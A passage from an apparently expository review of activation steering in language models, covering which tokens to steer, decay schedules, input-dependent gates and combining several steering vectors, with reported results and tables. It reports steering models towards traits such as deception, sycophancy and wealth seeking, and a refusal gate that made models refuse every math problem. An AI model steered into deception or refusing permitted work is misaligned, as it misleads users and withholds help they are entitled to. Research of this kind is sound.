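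Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of full steering's control and lost less accuracy, though full steering gave stronger control in some settings. In OLMo 3 7B, longer spans increased control modestly but reduced accuracy more. Prompting worked well for sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering worked better for safety and plain-text answers. The models may tend to box mathematical answers, which would make an instruction to use plain text harder to follow.

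The format tasks are the best evidence that a brief edit can have a lasting effect. Steering had ended by the time the model began writing out its reasoning, with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and the line that had to follow the required format came after that reasoning. The reasoning need not contain any trace of the format, so the stored keys and values probably carried much of the effect. Zhu and Zhu didn't test this, and they leave open how much of the effect passes through the internal state rather than the text.

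The comparison may somewhat understate how well full steering works. For addition, the researchers tried only four strengths, each ten times the one before. The best strength for any span could fall between two of these, and a poor choice probably does more harm when the edit is repeated at every token.

### Fading the strength out

A method can also reduce the strength gradually. If c₀ is the initial strength and t counts tokens from the last prompt token, the strength under linear and exponential decay is

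linear: c(t) = c₀ · max(1 − t/K, 0)

exponential: c(t) = c₀ · exp(−t/τ).

Linear decay reduces the steering strength to zero after K tokens, while exponential decay only approaches zero. With τ = 128, the value Zhu and Zhu used, exponential decay leaves 37% of the strength after 128 tokens and 2% after 512.

Scalena and colleagues tried reducing the steering strength linearly because the generated text increasingly supports the target behaviour, so later tokens should need less steering. Compared with constant steering at the same initial strength, linear decay kept most of the effect and lowered perplexity. At high strengths, decay still raised perplexity considerably for safety and formality.

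On OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu compared steering a short span of tokens with both kinds of decay and with two methods that adapt the strength at each token. Steering one token generally preserved more accuracy than the alternatives, and steering five gave more control with some loss of accuracy. The decaying and adaptive methods achieved more control in several settings, but didn't consistently improve both control and accuracy. Stopping abruptly after a short span is therefore a reasonable default when accuracy matters most, although the results don't rule out that a better-tuned decay would do better.

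### Replacing a prompt token, or many edits, with one

Zhu and Zhu also ask when editing an existing token can have the same effect on an attention head as adding a token to the prompt. A head's output is a weighted average of values. Suppose the last prompt token has weight 3 and value 2, and an added token would have weight 1 and value 6. Together they contribute a weight of 4 and a weighted sum of 3 × 2 + 1 × 6 = 12. Editing the last token to have weight 4 and value 3 contributes the same amounts without adding a token.

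The edit must therefore change both the token's value and its attention weight. This is always possible if some direction changes the token's attention score without changing its value. Many directions leave the value unchanged when a head compresses a 4,096-dimensional activation into a 128-dimensional value, but at least one of them must change the score for the current query.

The result applies to one attention head in one layer, with all other activations held fixed and without normalisation or positional encoding. The required edit depends on the prompt, the added token and the current query. Each later token has a new query, and the match stays exact only if the relevant attention scores keep the same relation to one another. Otherwise the error is at most proportional to the query's distance from the set of queries that preserve the match. A single edit may also be unable to produce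 a match in several heads at once. In OLMo 3 7B, with normalisation and positional encoding included, the error grew with the query's distance from that set and tended to grow with the number of added or steered tokens.

A related formula trades positions for strength. If a method adds λr at several positions, adding βr at just one of them has approximately the same effect on the head when

β = λ × (total attention to all the steered positions) / (attention to the one position).

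If five positions receive equal attention, β is 5λ. If the chosen position receives twice as much attention as each of the other four, β is 6λ/2 = 3λ. The formula assumes that the edit doesn't change the attention weights, and the error bound grows with the edit's effect on the attention scores. In a test against 128 steered positions, the predicted β gave the smallest average error of the strengths tried.

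Zhu and Zhu don't use the formula to set the strength in practice, because an edit that matches full steering may also reproduce its damage. The formula also doesn't give a single value for a whole response. If full steering continues, the number of edited positions keeps growing, so matching it later in the response generally takes a larger β.

### Steering a random share of the tokens

Steering a few tokens may be enough even if they don't come at the start. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered each token with probability p, whatever the token was. They used directions from sparse autoencoders to reduce toxicity and to steer towards fear and sadness in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. In the Llama model, steering half the tokens gave over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. Steering towards the emotions took more tokens, with about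 70% giving over 75% of the full effect. Perplexity and repetition rose with the share of tokens steered, and the best steering strength was higher when fewer tokens were steered.

*A Coin Flip Per Token* also tests a block version, which makes one random draw per text and steers either the whole opening window or nothing. For fear in the Llama model, steering random tokens had about twice the effect of steering a 32-token window at p = 0.5. This is weak evidence against steering the opening, because the block version left half the texts unsteered. Steering the window in every text might have worked about as well as steering random tokens.

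### Spending a fixed budget where it is needed

*Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) fixes the share of tokens to steer and examines which ones to choose. Its gates are applied to each token separately, unlike gates that are applied to the request as a whole. Each gate uses s = h·u, the coordinate of the unedited activation h along the desired direction u. To produce a behaviour, u is set to v, and to suppress it, u is set to −v, so a higher s always means better alignment with the target.

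The simpler gate, Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), steers a token if s is below a threshold, regardless of what came before. The researchers set the threshold on separate data so that the gate steers the intended share of tokens.

The feedback gate, Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS), also takes account of recent tokens. At each token it does the following:

1. It standardises the coordinate, ŝ = (s − μ)/σ, using the mean μ and standard deviation σ from calibration data.
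2. It computes the error e = 0.75 − ŝ, where 0.75 is the target level of alignment.
3. It updates a running average of the errors, ē ← 0.8ē + 0.2e, which mostly reflects the last five or so tokens.
4. It steers the token with probability p₀ + e + 0.2ē, cut off at 0 and 1. The constant p₀ keeps the overall share of steered tokens on budget.

Suppose μ = 10, σ = 4 and p₀ = −0.2, and the current token has s = 11. Then ŝ is 0.25 and e is 0.5. If recent tokens have been poorly aligned and the running average was 1, it becomes 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, and the probability of steering is −0.2 + 0.5 + 0.18 = 0.48. If the running average was 0, it becomes 0.1 and the probability is 0.32. With these settings, a lasting error raises the probability more than a brief one does, but the current token still has the largest effect.

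Eshraghi and colleagues prove that this feedback is stable for a range of settings, assuming that alignment responds linearly to steering. The running average reduces the remaining error but can't eliminate it. Because the gate reads and edits the same layer, earlier edits can affect its readings only through the words the model has written, not through stored keys and values.

With the fewest tokens steered, CFP and CLABS changed the behaviour two to three times as much as random gating or high-entropy gating, which steers where the model is most uncertain about the next word. With about half the tokens steered, CLABS achieved 89 to 92% of full steering's effect on the emotion targets. The next table shows the side effects of steering Gemma-2-2B to reduce toxicity when it follows ordinary instructions. The last column shows how often a judge model, GPT-5 mini, preferred the steered answer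 to the unsteered one.

| Tokens steered | Perplexity | Steered answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | – |
| Half, by CLABS | 23.9 | 56.2% |
| Half, by CFP | 24.5 | 57.1% |
| Half, where entropy is high | 28.1 | 54.0% |
| Half, at random | 30.2 | 50.1% |
| All | 41.2 | 43.2% |

Low perplexity didn't guarantee helpful answers. With fear as the target and the same budget, the judge preferred CLABS's answers to the unsteered ones only 44.6% of the time.

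Most of the benefit seems to come from reading the current token. In a separate test with half the tokens steered, a constant steering probability reduced the toxicity score by 0.12. Reacting to the current error reduced it by 0.21, and adding the running average brought the reduction to 0.24. That last gain is only slightly larger than the variation between runs (about 0.02). CFP is therefore a sensible first choice unless the budget is very tight, in which case Eshraghi and colleagues found CLABS strongest.

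The set-up may also favour gates that pick poorly aligned tokens. After each edit, a safeguard keeps the activation's coordinate along v between 0 and 40. In the Gemma model, steering towards an emotion adds 30, so a token already at 25 can rise by at most 15. Random gating selects some of these tokens, which then get less than the full increase. All the gates used the same strength, so the comparison doesn't show whether steering every token at a lower strength would work as well as steering half of them.

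### Vectors trained for the prompt alone

In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues train a vector by adding it only to a few prompt tokens, the same positions where they will apply it when steering.

On ten concepts in Qwen2.5-32B, steering the first two and last two prompt tokens worked best, with an overall score of 1.16, compared with 1.08 for the last four tokens and 0.94 for the first four. Steering the whole prompt expressed the concepts most strongly but scored only 0.88 because the answers were worse in other ways.

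The next comparison was between the four-token version and vectors applied to all tokens, with a preference loss used for both. Overall scores come from AxBench, and accuracy comes from a small set of grade-school math problems.

| Method | Score, Gemma-2-9B | Accuracy, Gemma-2-9B | Score, Qwen2.5-32B | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | – | 93.0% | – | 97.0% |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 88.6% | 1.060 | 93.4% |
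| Vector at all tokens | 0.886 | 4.2% | 0.982 | 6.9% |
| Vector at four prompt tokens | 0.905 | 66.8% | 1.102 | 79.2% |

The all-token and prompt-only vectors differ little in AxBench score for the Gemma model, but they differ greatly in accuracy for both models. Halving the strength of the all-token vector in Qwen2.5-32B also raised accuracy, to 77.6%, almost the level of the prompt-only vector. But when the prompt contained an instruction to avoid the concept, halving the strength cut the overall score from 0.925 to 0.141. The prompt-only vector scored 0.775 on this test, so limiting the vector to the prompt gave a better compromise than reducing its strength.

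Attention patterns suggest why. In one example with Gemma-2-2B, all-token steering shifted attention away from the words of the instruction and towards the marker at the start of the text. Prompt-only steering kept attention much closer to normal.

Even for the same concept, vectors trained to steer only the prompt and vectors trained to steer all tokens had cosine similarities below 0.25. Bao and colleagues conclude that vectors made for all tokens, including differences in means, can't simply be reused to steer only the prompt. Zhu and Zhu nevertheless got good results from differences in means at a single prompt token. They computed those vectors from activations at the last prompt token, which is also where they started steering. Their targets, such as politeness, may also be easier to trigger than the narrow topics in AxBench.

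### When timing matters

Some behaviours have to be steered at a particular word. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) steered grammatical tense and aspect (the difference between "she drives" and "she is driving"). In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to repeat the sentence "It is snowing" while a vector pushed it towards the past tense.

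| Where the vector is added | Output |
|---|---|
| All verb tokens in the prompt's sentence | It was snowing. |
| Last verb token in the prompt's sentence | It is snowing. |
| Last prompt token | It is snowing. |
| Generated token just before the verb | It was snowing. |
| All generated verb tokens | It is snowing. |
| Latest token at every generation step | It was a day… |

The model predicts "is" or "was" while processing "It", so that is the token to steer. Steering at the verb is too late, because the verb has already been generated. At the last prompt token, the model is predicting "It", which is the same in either tense, and the effect that remained at the next step was too weak to change the verb. Steering at every step changed the tense but did not preserve the rest of the sentence.

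In tests by Klerings and colleagues, steering the prompt tokens worked only when the model had to repeat a sentence. When it had to rewrite a sentence in another tense or aspect, only steering during generation worked. The tests covered only two tenses, with three examples per task, so they show that this can happen, but not how often.

### Long prompts and long answers

Editing only a few tokens can also have less effect when the prompt is long. Bao and colleagues trained their vectors on prompts averaging about 17 tokens, so four edited tokens made up almost a quarter of the text. The mathematics prompts, which included worked examples, were about 1,000 tokens long. In Gemma-2-9B, concept expression on these prompts was 0.61 out of 2 for the prompt-only vector and 1.35 for the all-token vector. The gap was smaller in Qwen2.5-32B (1.02 against 1.28), and the prompt-only vector had the higher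 overall score there because its answers were better in other respects.

Long answers are less well tested. Zhu and Zhu limited answers to 512 tokens when steering towards safety, sentiment or politeness. They allowed much longer solutions to mathematics problems, but the format mattered only in the final line. They suggest testing longer outputs and tasks that need control at several stages. An essay that must stay in Italian throughout would be a demanding test, because a method can't correct a lapse into English once it has stopped steering.

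## Steering only when the input calls for it

A constant intervention acts on every input, including those that need no change. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) steered a model away from writing about bananas and towards refusing. Given the opening "Once upon a time", the unsteered model wrote about an old man who lived in a forest. When steered with contrastive activation addition, it wrote about creating an instance of a "User" class, as if answering a programming question.

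Setting the coordinate along v to a fixed value, instead of adding to it, avoids overshooting. But it would still change the activations for an unrelated input, such as this fairy tale.

There are two remedies, and both work through the gate g in

h ← h + gαv.

A switch sets g to 0 or 1, usually once per request. A dial varies g with the current activation, often from token to token. Unlike the token gates of Eshraghi and colleagues, the gates in this section don't aim to steer a fixed share of tokens.

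### A switch that reads the prompt

Conditional activation steering (CAST), which Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced, adds a refusal vector only if the prompt looks harmful. Besides the steering vector v, it needs a condition vector c. The researchers average the activations over all the tokens of each harmful and harmless prompt, centre these averages, and take their first principal component as c. The gate is

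g = 1 if |h·c| / (‖h‖‖c‖) > θ, and 0 otherwise.

Lee and colleagues write the score as the cosine between h and its projection onto c, which is the same quantity, and in practice they also apply tanh to the projection. They use a grid search to choose the layer, the threshold θ and whether to steer above or below it, maximising F1 on the training prompts. The method checks the condition once, while the model processes the prompt, and if the condition is met, it adds v at every later step.

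The training data were 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts and an equal number of ordinary instructions. On 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones, the models refused at these rates:

| Model and prompts | Unsteered | Always steered | Steered by CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro, harmful | 19.3% | 98.0% | 83.3% |
| Hermes 2 Pro, harmless | 1.0% | 91.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B, harmful | 45.8% | 100.0% | 90.7% |
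| Qwen 1.5 1.8B, harmless | 0.0% | 96.4% | 2.2% |
| Zephyr Beta, harmful | 35.8% | 99.3% | 88.2% |
| Zephyr Beta, harmless | 0.2% | 94.8% | 6.8% |

With the gate, all seven models that Lee and colleagues tested refused fewer than 7% of harmless prompts. Reversing the inequality makes a model answer only one kind of question, such as health questions, and refuse everything else. The refusals extended to topics missing from the training data, and the method worked best when the permitted category was very different in meaning from the others.

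### When few requests need steering

That test had almost as many harmful prompts as harmless ones, but requests that need steering may be rare in practice. If 1% of 10,000 requests need steering, a gate that detects 95% of those and gives a false alarm on 5% of the rest will steer 95 of the 100 requests that need it and 495 of the 9,900 that don't. Only 16% of its interventions would be warranted, compared with 95% on a balanced test.

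The gate is still much better than constant steering, which would disturb all 9,900. If a wrong intervention does a tenth as much harm as a right one does good, the gate's net benefit is 95 − 49.5 = 45.5 units, compared with 100 − 990 = −890 for constant steering. But if a wrong intervention does more than about a fifth as much harm as a right one does good, not steering at all would be better.

CAST raised Hermes 2 Pro's refusals by 64 percentage points on harmful prompts and by 1.4 points on harmless ones. At this base rate, that would mean 64 more correct refusals and about 139 more wrong ones per 10,000 requests. The 1.4 points come from only seven of the 500 harmless prompts, so the number of wrong refusals could easily be half or double this estimate.

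The best threshold also depends on how many requests need steering. Suppose a gate with a stricter threshold detects 80% of the requests that need steering and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. On balanced data, its F1 score is 0.89, below the looser gate's 0.95. When 1% of requests need steering, the stricter gate scores 0.70 and the looser one 0.28. A threshold tuned on balanced data, as in CAST, is therefore likely to be too loose when few requests need steering.

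Reported gains should be reweighted in the same way. In this example, an improvement measured on prompts that need steering applies to 100 requests, while a loss on ordinary tasks applies to 9,900. Losing one percentage point of accuracy on those 9,900 would add 99 wrong answers, almost one for every request that needed steering.

### Prompts unlike the training data

A measured false-alarm rate holds only for harmless requests that resemble the ones in the test. *AlphaSteer* (2025), which proposes a rival method, ran CAST on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. Accuracy fell to 0% in every model because the gate classified the problems as harmful and the models refused to answer them. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gate steered when the score was below the threshold, and most of the problems scored below it. This rule may partly explain the refusals, since a prompt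 that has little to do with c tends to score low whether or not it is harmful.

COBRAS, the method in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, has a gate for this situation. Its steering rotates each activation in ten small steps, towards nearby desired examples and away from nearby undesired ones. The weights on the examples come partly from a Schrödinger bridge, a model of how random motion would most plausibly carry the undesired group to the desired one. The gate uses weights from the same bridge to measure how well the examples cover the prompt's last activation x:

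support(x) = [Σ φⱼ K(x, hⱼ⁻)] · [Σ ψᵢ K(x, hᵢ⁺)].

Here hⱼ⁻ and hᵢ⁺ are undesired and desired examples, φⱼ and ψᵢ are their weights, and K shrinks towards zero as the angle between two activations grows. If r is the share of reference prompts with more support than x, then

g = min(1, (1 − r)/(1 − p)).

With p = 0.7, a prompt gets full steering if r is at most 0.7, half if r is 0.85, and none if every reference prompt has more support. The steering strength stays fixed for the whole answer.

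COBRAS also has a dial, so the length of each rotation step is

(T/10) · s · g · angle(x, μ), where s = 1/(1 + exp(2κ cos(x, μ))).

In this formula x is the current token's activation before steering, μ is the difference-in-means direction and T is the overall strength. With κ = 20, s is 0.98 at a cosine of −0.1, 0.5 at 0 and 0.02 at 0.1, so activations that already point towards the desired behaviour hardly move. Replacing s with a constant, and shortening the steps to match the average strength, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's TruthfulQA score from 63.6 to 50.4. The answers were about as truthful but much less informative.

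The next table gives results for methods that the researchers fitted on TruthfulQA and also ran on other tasks with the same model. The distance gate is a simpler version that uses only the distance from the prompt to the undesired examples.

| Method | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 43.0 | 48.7 | 61.6 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 61.0 | 15.8 | 59.8 |
| The same with the distance gate | 58.6 | 48.9 | 61.6 |
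| COBRAS without a gate | 68.1 | 1.3 | 48.5 |
| COBRAS with the support gate (p = 0.8) | 64.8 | 48.6 | 61.6 |

Some loss on TruthfulQA is built into the support gate. On prompts just like the reference set, the average g is p + (1 − p)/2, or 0.85 when p is 0.7, and the researchers measured 0.851. The average was 0.07 on GSM8K and zero on MMLU, but the prompts for both tests include worked examples and those for TruthfulQA don't, so the difference in format alone could explain the low values. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions presented in the TruthfulQA format, the gate let through 50% and 31% of the steering.

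The distance gate is harder to set than the support gate. Its formula is g = 1/(1 + (ρ/ρ₀)²⁰⁰), where ρ is the distance to the 32nd-nearest undesired example. The gate is nearly an on/off switch, since a prompt with ρ 1% below ρ₀ gets 88% of the steering and one with ρ 1% above it gets 12%. Moving ρ₀ from the 98th to the 99.5th percentile of distances among the undesired examples cut COBRAS's GSM8K accuracy from 47.5% to 11.6%. Raising the support gate's p from 0.6 to 0.9 cut accuracy only from 49.7% to 43.6%.

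An input's similarity to the training data does not determine whether it needs steering. In the base-rate example, a support gate could prevent false alarms on mathematics problems, but not on harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. It would also withhold steering from a harmful request of an unfamiliar kind.

### Rewinding an answer that goes wrong

A prompt may not reveal whether the answer will be false. When Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Steering When Necessary*, applied a truthfulness classifier to the questions in TruthfulQA, most of its probabilities fell between 0.3 and 0.5, too close together to be of much use. Their method checks the answer instead, after every generated token. It uses probes on 24 attention heads, trained on true and false answers as in inference-time intervention, and averages their estimates into a probability p that the answer is going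 wrong. The strength is

r = αp if p > β, and 0 otherwise.

When p exceeds β, the method deletes the last ten tokens and regenerates them, adding rθ to each selected head, where θ is that head's probe direction. Steering then continues for the rest of the answer. The strength r is 0 when p is below β and increases with p above it. With α = 60 and β = 0.4, r is 0 at p = 0.39, about 25 at p = 0.41 and 48 at p = 0.8.

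Cheng and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn, using Llama 2 7B Chat. Written answers are scored by truthfulness and informativeness together.

| Version | Written answers | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 66.5 | 33.4 |
| Constant strength on every input | 76.1 | 38.3 |
| Full method | 80.6 | 48.7 |
| No rewinding | 62.1 | 35.0 |
| Decision based on the question alone | 72.6 | 41.9 |
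| Fixed strength behind the switch | 82.1 | 43.0 |

Rewinding made the largest difference. Cheng and colleagues explain that steering after a deviation comes too late to correct it. That would explain a small gain without rewinding, but the score fell below the unsteered model's, which suggests that changing course mid-answer also does damage. Adjusting the steering strength helped on multiple-choice questions and slightly hurt written answers. Even with selective steering, the share of informative answers fell from 99.5% to 85.8%.

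Checking at every token increases the chance of a false alarm during an answer. If each check had a 0.1% false-alarm rate and the checks were independent, 9.5% of 100-token answers would trigger unnecessary steering. Neighbouring tokens have similar activations, so the real increase should be smaller, but a per-token error rate still can't be used as a per-request rate. The probes and directions also improved multiple-choice scores on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, but these are also factual questions, so they don't test how the gate behaves on unrelated requests.

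### Using a classifier's probability as the dial

Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS) uses a classifier at each layer to set the strength for each token:

g(h) = sigmoid(w·h + b).

The gate can scale any steering operation. For addition, the result is h + g(h)αv. The classifier learns to separate 32 sentences that show the unwanted behaviour from 32 control sentences that steering should not change. Because there are no labels for individual tokens, it trains on each sentence's average activation, reduced to five principal components. During generation, it scores individual tokens. Gating slowed generation by 2 to 6% compared with plain addition.

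To test DSAS on toxicity, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues set each method to the strength that gave the lowest toxicity score within the same two limits. Perplexity on Wikipedia could rise by at most 5%, and MMLU accuracy could fall by at most 3%.

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
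| The same with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |

At these settings, MMLU accuracy with DSAS was within 0.2 points of accuracy with constant strength. DSAS reduced the damage on ordinary text enough to allow stronger steering, which the researchers used to lower toxicity. Someone whose users seldom prompt toxic text might prefer a lower strength and less damage.

The classifier's training data imply that half of all inputs are toxic. If only 1% are, an activation that the classifier scores at 0.9 has about an 8% probability of coming from a toxic input, but it still gets 90% of the full strength. A useless classifier would output about 0.5 for every input and steer them all at half strength. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues count this return to ordinary steering partly as an advantage, but it is the more harmful way to fail when few inputs need steering. One of their fixes multiplies g by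 2A − 1, where A is the classifier's accuracy on held-out data, so the strength drops to zero at A = 0.5.

They also trained the gate jointly with a steering map. Training moves the activations of toxic sentences towards those of non-toxic ones, and the loss penalises any change to the activations of control sentences. Without that penalty, the gate learned values close to 1 for all inputs.

### Training the dial on desired answers

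Contextual linear activation steering (CLAS) learns strengths that make the model write the desired answer. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, keep a precomputed direction d at each layer and add a trainable sensing vector c and constant b:

h ← h + (c·h + b)d.

With c = (0.5, −1) and b = 1, the strength is −1.5 for h = (3, 4) and 2 for h = (4, 1). Because the sign can change, CLAS could make one field of a structured answer more positive and another more negative. CLAS learns c and b from ten pairs of prompts and desired answers, using the ordinary language-modelling loss. Training took about three minutes for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with an hour for a grid search over constant strengths.

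The tests covered 11 tasks, including step-by-step arithmetic, translation and writing in a grandiloquent style, and used 50 new prompts for each. The table gives average accuracy with difference-in-means directions.

| Model | Constant strength | DSAS | CLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.0 | 67.7 | 82.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.6 | 73.7 | 87.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.9 | 73.8 | 77.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 46.8 | 48.1 | 58.6 |

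DSAS learns to steer less when the input doesn't call for it, which couldn't help in this test because every prompt called for steering. Hsu and colleagues nonetheless conclude from the DSAS column that adapting the strength doesn't help much by itself.

Better timing also explains only part of CLAS's own gain. Its edit is a small learned map, a fixed vector plus a rank-one matrix applied to h, with separate parameters at every layer, whereas the constant baseline uses one strength for all layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, CLAS reached 72.4% even with random directions, compared with 32.0% for constant steering along them. It reached 86.5% with directions from a trained probe, so the direction matters, but training c evidently accounts for much of the performance. The gains were largest for avoiding repetition (35 points, averaged over the models) and step-by-step arithmetic (34 points). The gain was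 1.5 points for positive sentiment, and constant strength did better for grandiloquent style.

The researchers looked for side effects by steering models towards one task and testing them on all 11. CLAS was among the least disruptive methods, but constant steering was competitive for two of the three target tasks. This is unsurprising, because CLAS's training examples include no requests that should be left unsteered.

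### Copying the way a prompt steers

An instruction in the prompt also changes activations. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured this effect by generating an answer with an instruction, such as one to be sycophantic, then running the same answer through the model without the instruction and taking the difference in activations at each token. In Llama-3.2-3B, the difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others.

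Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), imitates this pattern with

h ← h + α·ReLU(w·h + b)·z.

If w·h + b is 1.5, the token is steered with strength 1.5α, and if it is −0.4, the token is not steered. Training fits w, b and the direction z together. One version minimises the squared difference between the steered activations and those the instruction produced, and the other raises the probability of the instructed answer. For the personality traits, a judge first removes incoherent answers and those in which the instruction failed, so PSR is trained only on examples where prompting worked.

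Heyman and Vandeputte compared PSR with constant vectors trained on the same squared-difference loss. They steered towards three traits, including sycophancy, and adjusted the strength until the answers had a coherence score of 80. These are the trait scores:

| Model | Constant, one layer | PSR, one layer | Constant, all layers | PSR, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 79.3 | 91.1 | 98.9 | 98.6 |
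| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 99.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.6 | 83.3 | 96.1 | 96.8 |

Varying the steering strength between tokens helped in all three models when only one layer was steered, but the advantage almost disappeared when every layer was steered. Heyman and Vandeputte found that constant edits at every layer also produced activations close to those from prompting, which suggests that later layers can redistribute the effect of a constant edit to the right tokens.

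The gap was larger for formatting instructions. When trained for likely answers, one-layer PSR followed 66.1% of them in Gemma-2-9B, compared with 13.4% for a constant vector. Steering all layers raised these figures to 71.9% and 50.4%, but PSR's coherence score fell to 82.3, compared with 94.4 for the constant vectors. In Mistral-7B, constant vectors at all layers followed more instructions than PSR did (69.2% and 61.1%). For some instructions, the squared-difference loss barely improved during training, so a single direction probably can't reproduce the prompt's effect. On AxBench, PSR with all layers scored above prompting, but in Gemma-2-9B the one-layer version trained on squared differences scored about the same as a constant vector (0.900 and 0.903).

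Like CLAS, PSR learns where in an answer to steer when the behaviour is wanted throughout. Heyman and Vandeputte found that examples of the wanted behaviour were enough for training, but a method trained only on these can't learn to leave unrelated requests unsteered. If most requests need no steering, either method would need a separate check that decides whether to steer, or control examples in its training data, as in the jointly trained version of DSAS.

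## Steering several behaviours at once

A user may want an answer that is in Italian, brief and polite. The obvious approach is to compute a steering vector for each property and add them all:

h ← h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …

This sum can fail even if every vector in it works well alone.

### What goes wrong in a sum

Suppose two steering vectors, v₁ and v₂, each have length one and their cosine similarity is 0.5. Adding v₁ raises the activation's projection onto v₁ by 1, and adding v₂ raises it by another 0.5. The projection onto v₂ also rises by 1.5 in total. If the cosine similarity is negative, the vectors partly cancel.

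Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, found both positive and negative cosines between the vectors for five conversational tones in Llama-3.2-3B. At layer 14, the cosine was 0.46 between casual and empathetic, and −0.45 between concise and expert. Adding unit vectors for both concise and expert would therefore raise the projection onto each by only 0.55, rather than 1.

Rescaling can correct a known overlap. If two unit vectors have a cosine of 0.5, adding two thirds of each raises both projections by exactly 1. At a cosine of −0.45, the same increase requires 1.82 times each vector, and the combined edit has length 1.9, compared with 1.4 for two perpendicular unit vectors. Correcting for opposed directions makes the total shift larger, which brings the model closer to incoherence. The shift also grows with the number of behaviours, and five perpendicular unit vectors give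 an edit of length 2.2. Without rescaling, the longest vector dominates the sum. Among five personality traits, the longest vector was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7 of the same model.

Even perpendicular vectors can interfere, because one edit changes the activations that another depends on. A politeness vector computed from English text may have a different effect once a language vector has moved the activations towards Italian.

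### Putting each vector in its own layer

In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) tried to steer Llama 2 7B Chat on five behaviours: myopia (preferring immediate rewards), wealth seeking, political sycophancy, agreeableness and anti-immigration views. They measured how often the model picked the answer that matched the behaviour in two-option questions. Separate vectors at layer 15 worked for every behaviour except sycophancy.

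They then merged the five vectors into one, using sums and means, with and without scaling each vector by its behaviour's tuned strength. Only myopia still showed substantial effects in the intended direction. Anti-immigration answers generally moved the wrong way, and wealth seeking barely changed under any version. A mean cuts each vector to a fifth of its strength, so the weak results from the means could come from this dilution rather than from interference between the vectors, but the sums also did poorly.

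Injecting the vectors at five different layers worked better. Myopia (layer 11) and wealth seeking (layer 12) responded about as well as they had alone. Agreeableness (layer 14) and anti-immigration (layer 15) responded more weakly and less predictably. Accuracy at predicting the next token of ordinary text and code fell by only a couple of percentage points at a strength of 1 in either direction.

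Vectors added at separate layers still overlap, because a vector added at layer 11 remains in the residual stream at layer 15. The last vectors are also added to activations that all the earlier ones have changed, which could explain why the behaviours at layers 14 and 15 did worse. Van der Weij and colleagues used only one order, so the behaviours themselves could equally be the cause.

### ORBIT: one rotation for all behaviours

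Angular Steering rotates activations in a fixed plane, and ORBIT extends it to several behaviours. For each behaviour, ORBIT takes the plane spanned by the difference in means and the main direction in which the contrastive pairs vary. It then merges the planes into one subspace with at most 2K dimensions for K behaviours, using perpendicular axes so that a shared direction is not counted twice.

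At each generated token, ORBIT edits the inputs to every attention and feed-forward block as follows:

1. It computes a gate for each behaviour, gₖ = max(0, −h·vₖ), where vₖ is the unit difference-in-means vector. The gate is zero if the activation already points towards the behaviour.
2. It adds up the gated directions, r = g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + …, and scales the result to length one to get a target t.
3. It replaces the part of h inside the subspace with a vector of the same length along t, and leaves the rest of h unchanged.

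Suppose two behaviours have perpendicular directions and an activation has coordinates (−3, −4) along them, with nothing else in the subspace. The gates are 3 and 4, the target is (0.6, 0.8), and the new coordinates are (3, 4).

If the coordinates are (−3, 4) instead, only the first gate opens and the target is (1, 0). The paper's pseudocode then gives new coordinates of (5, 0), so correcting the first behaviour also reduces the second behaviour's coordinate from 4 to 0. The paper's description also allows a rotation restricted to the first behaviour's own plane, which would keep the second coordinate at 4.

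An optional fourth step, the boost, adds a multiple of each behaviour's contrastive difference, scaled by its gate. Ghasemi and colleagues tested every combination of up to three tones and up to three traits, in three models. The traits were deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy. A judge model scored each target from 0 to 10, and the table gives the average gain over the unsteered model. The third method, K-Steering, follows the gradient of a classifier.

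| Targets | Method | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traits | Adding vectors | 1.22 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Traits | K-Steering | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Traits | ORBIT | 2.09 | 1.91 | 1.73 |
| Tones | Adding vectors | 2.22 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Tones | K-Steering | 0.36 | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| Tones | ORBIT | 2.51 | 1.12 | 0.48 |

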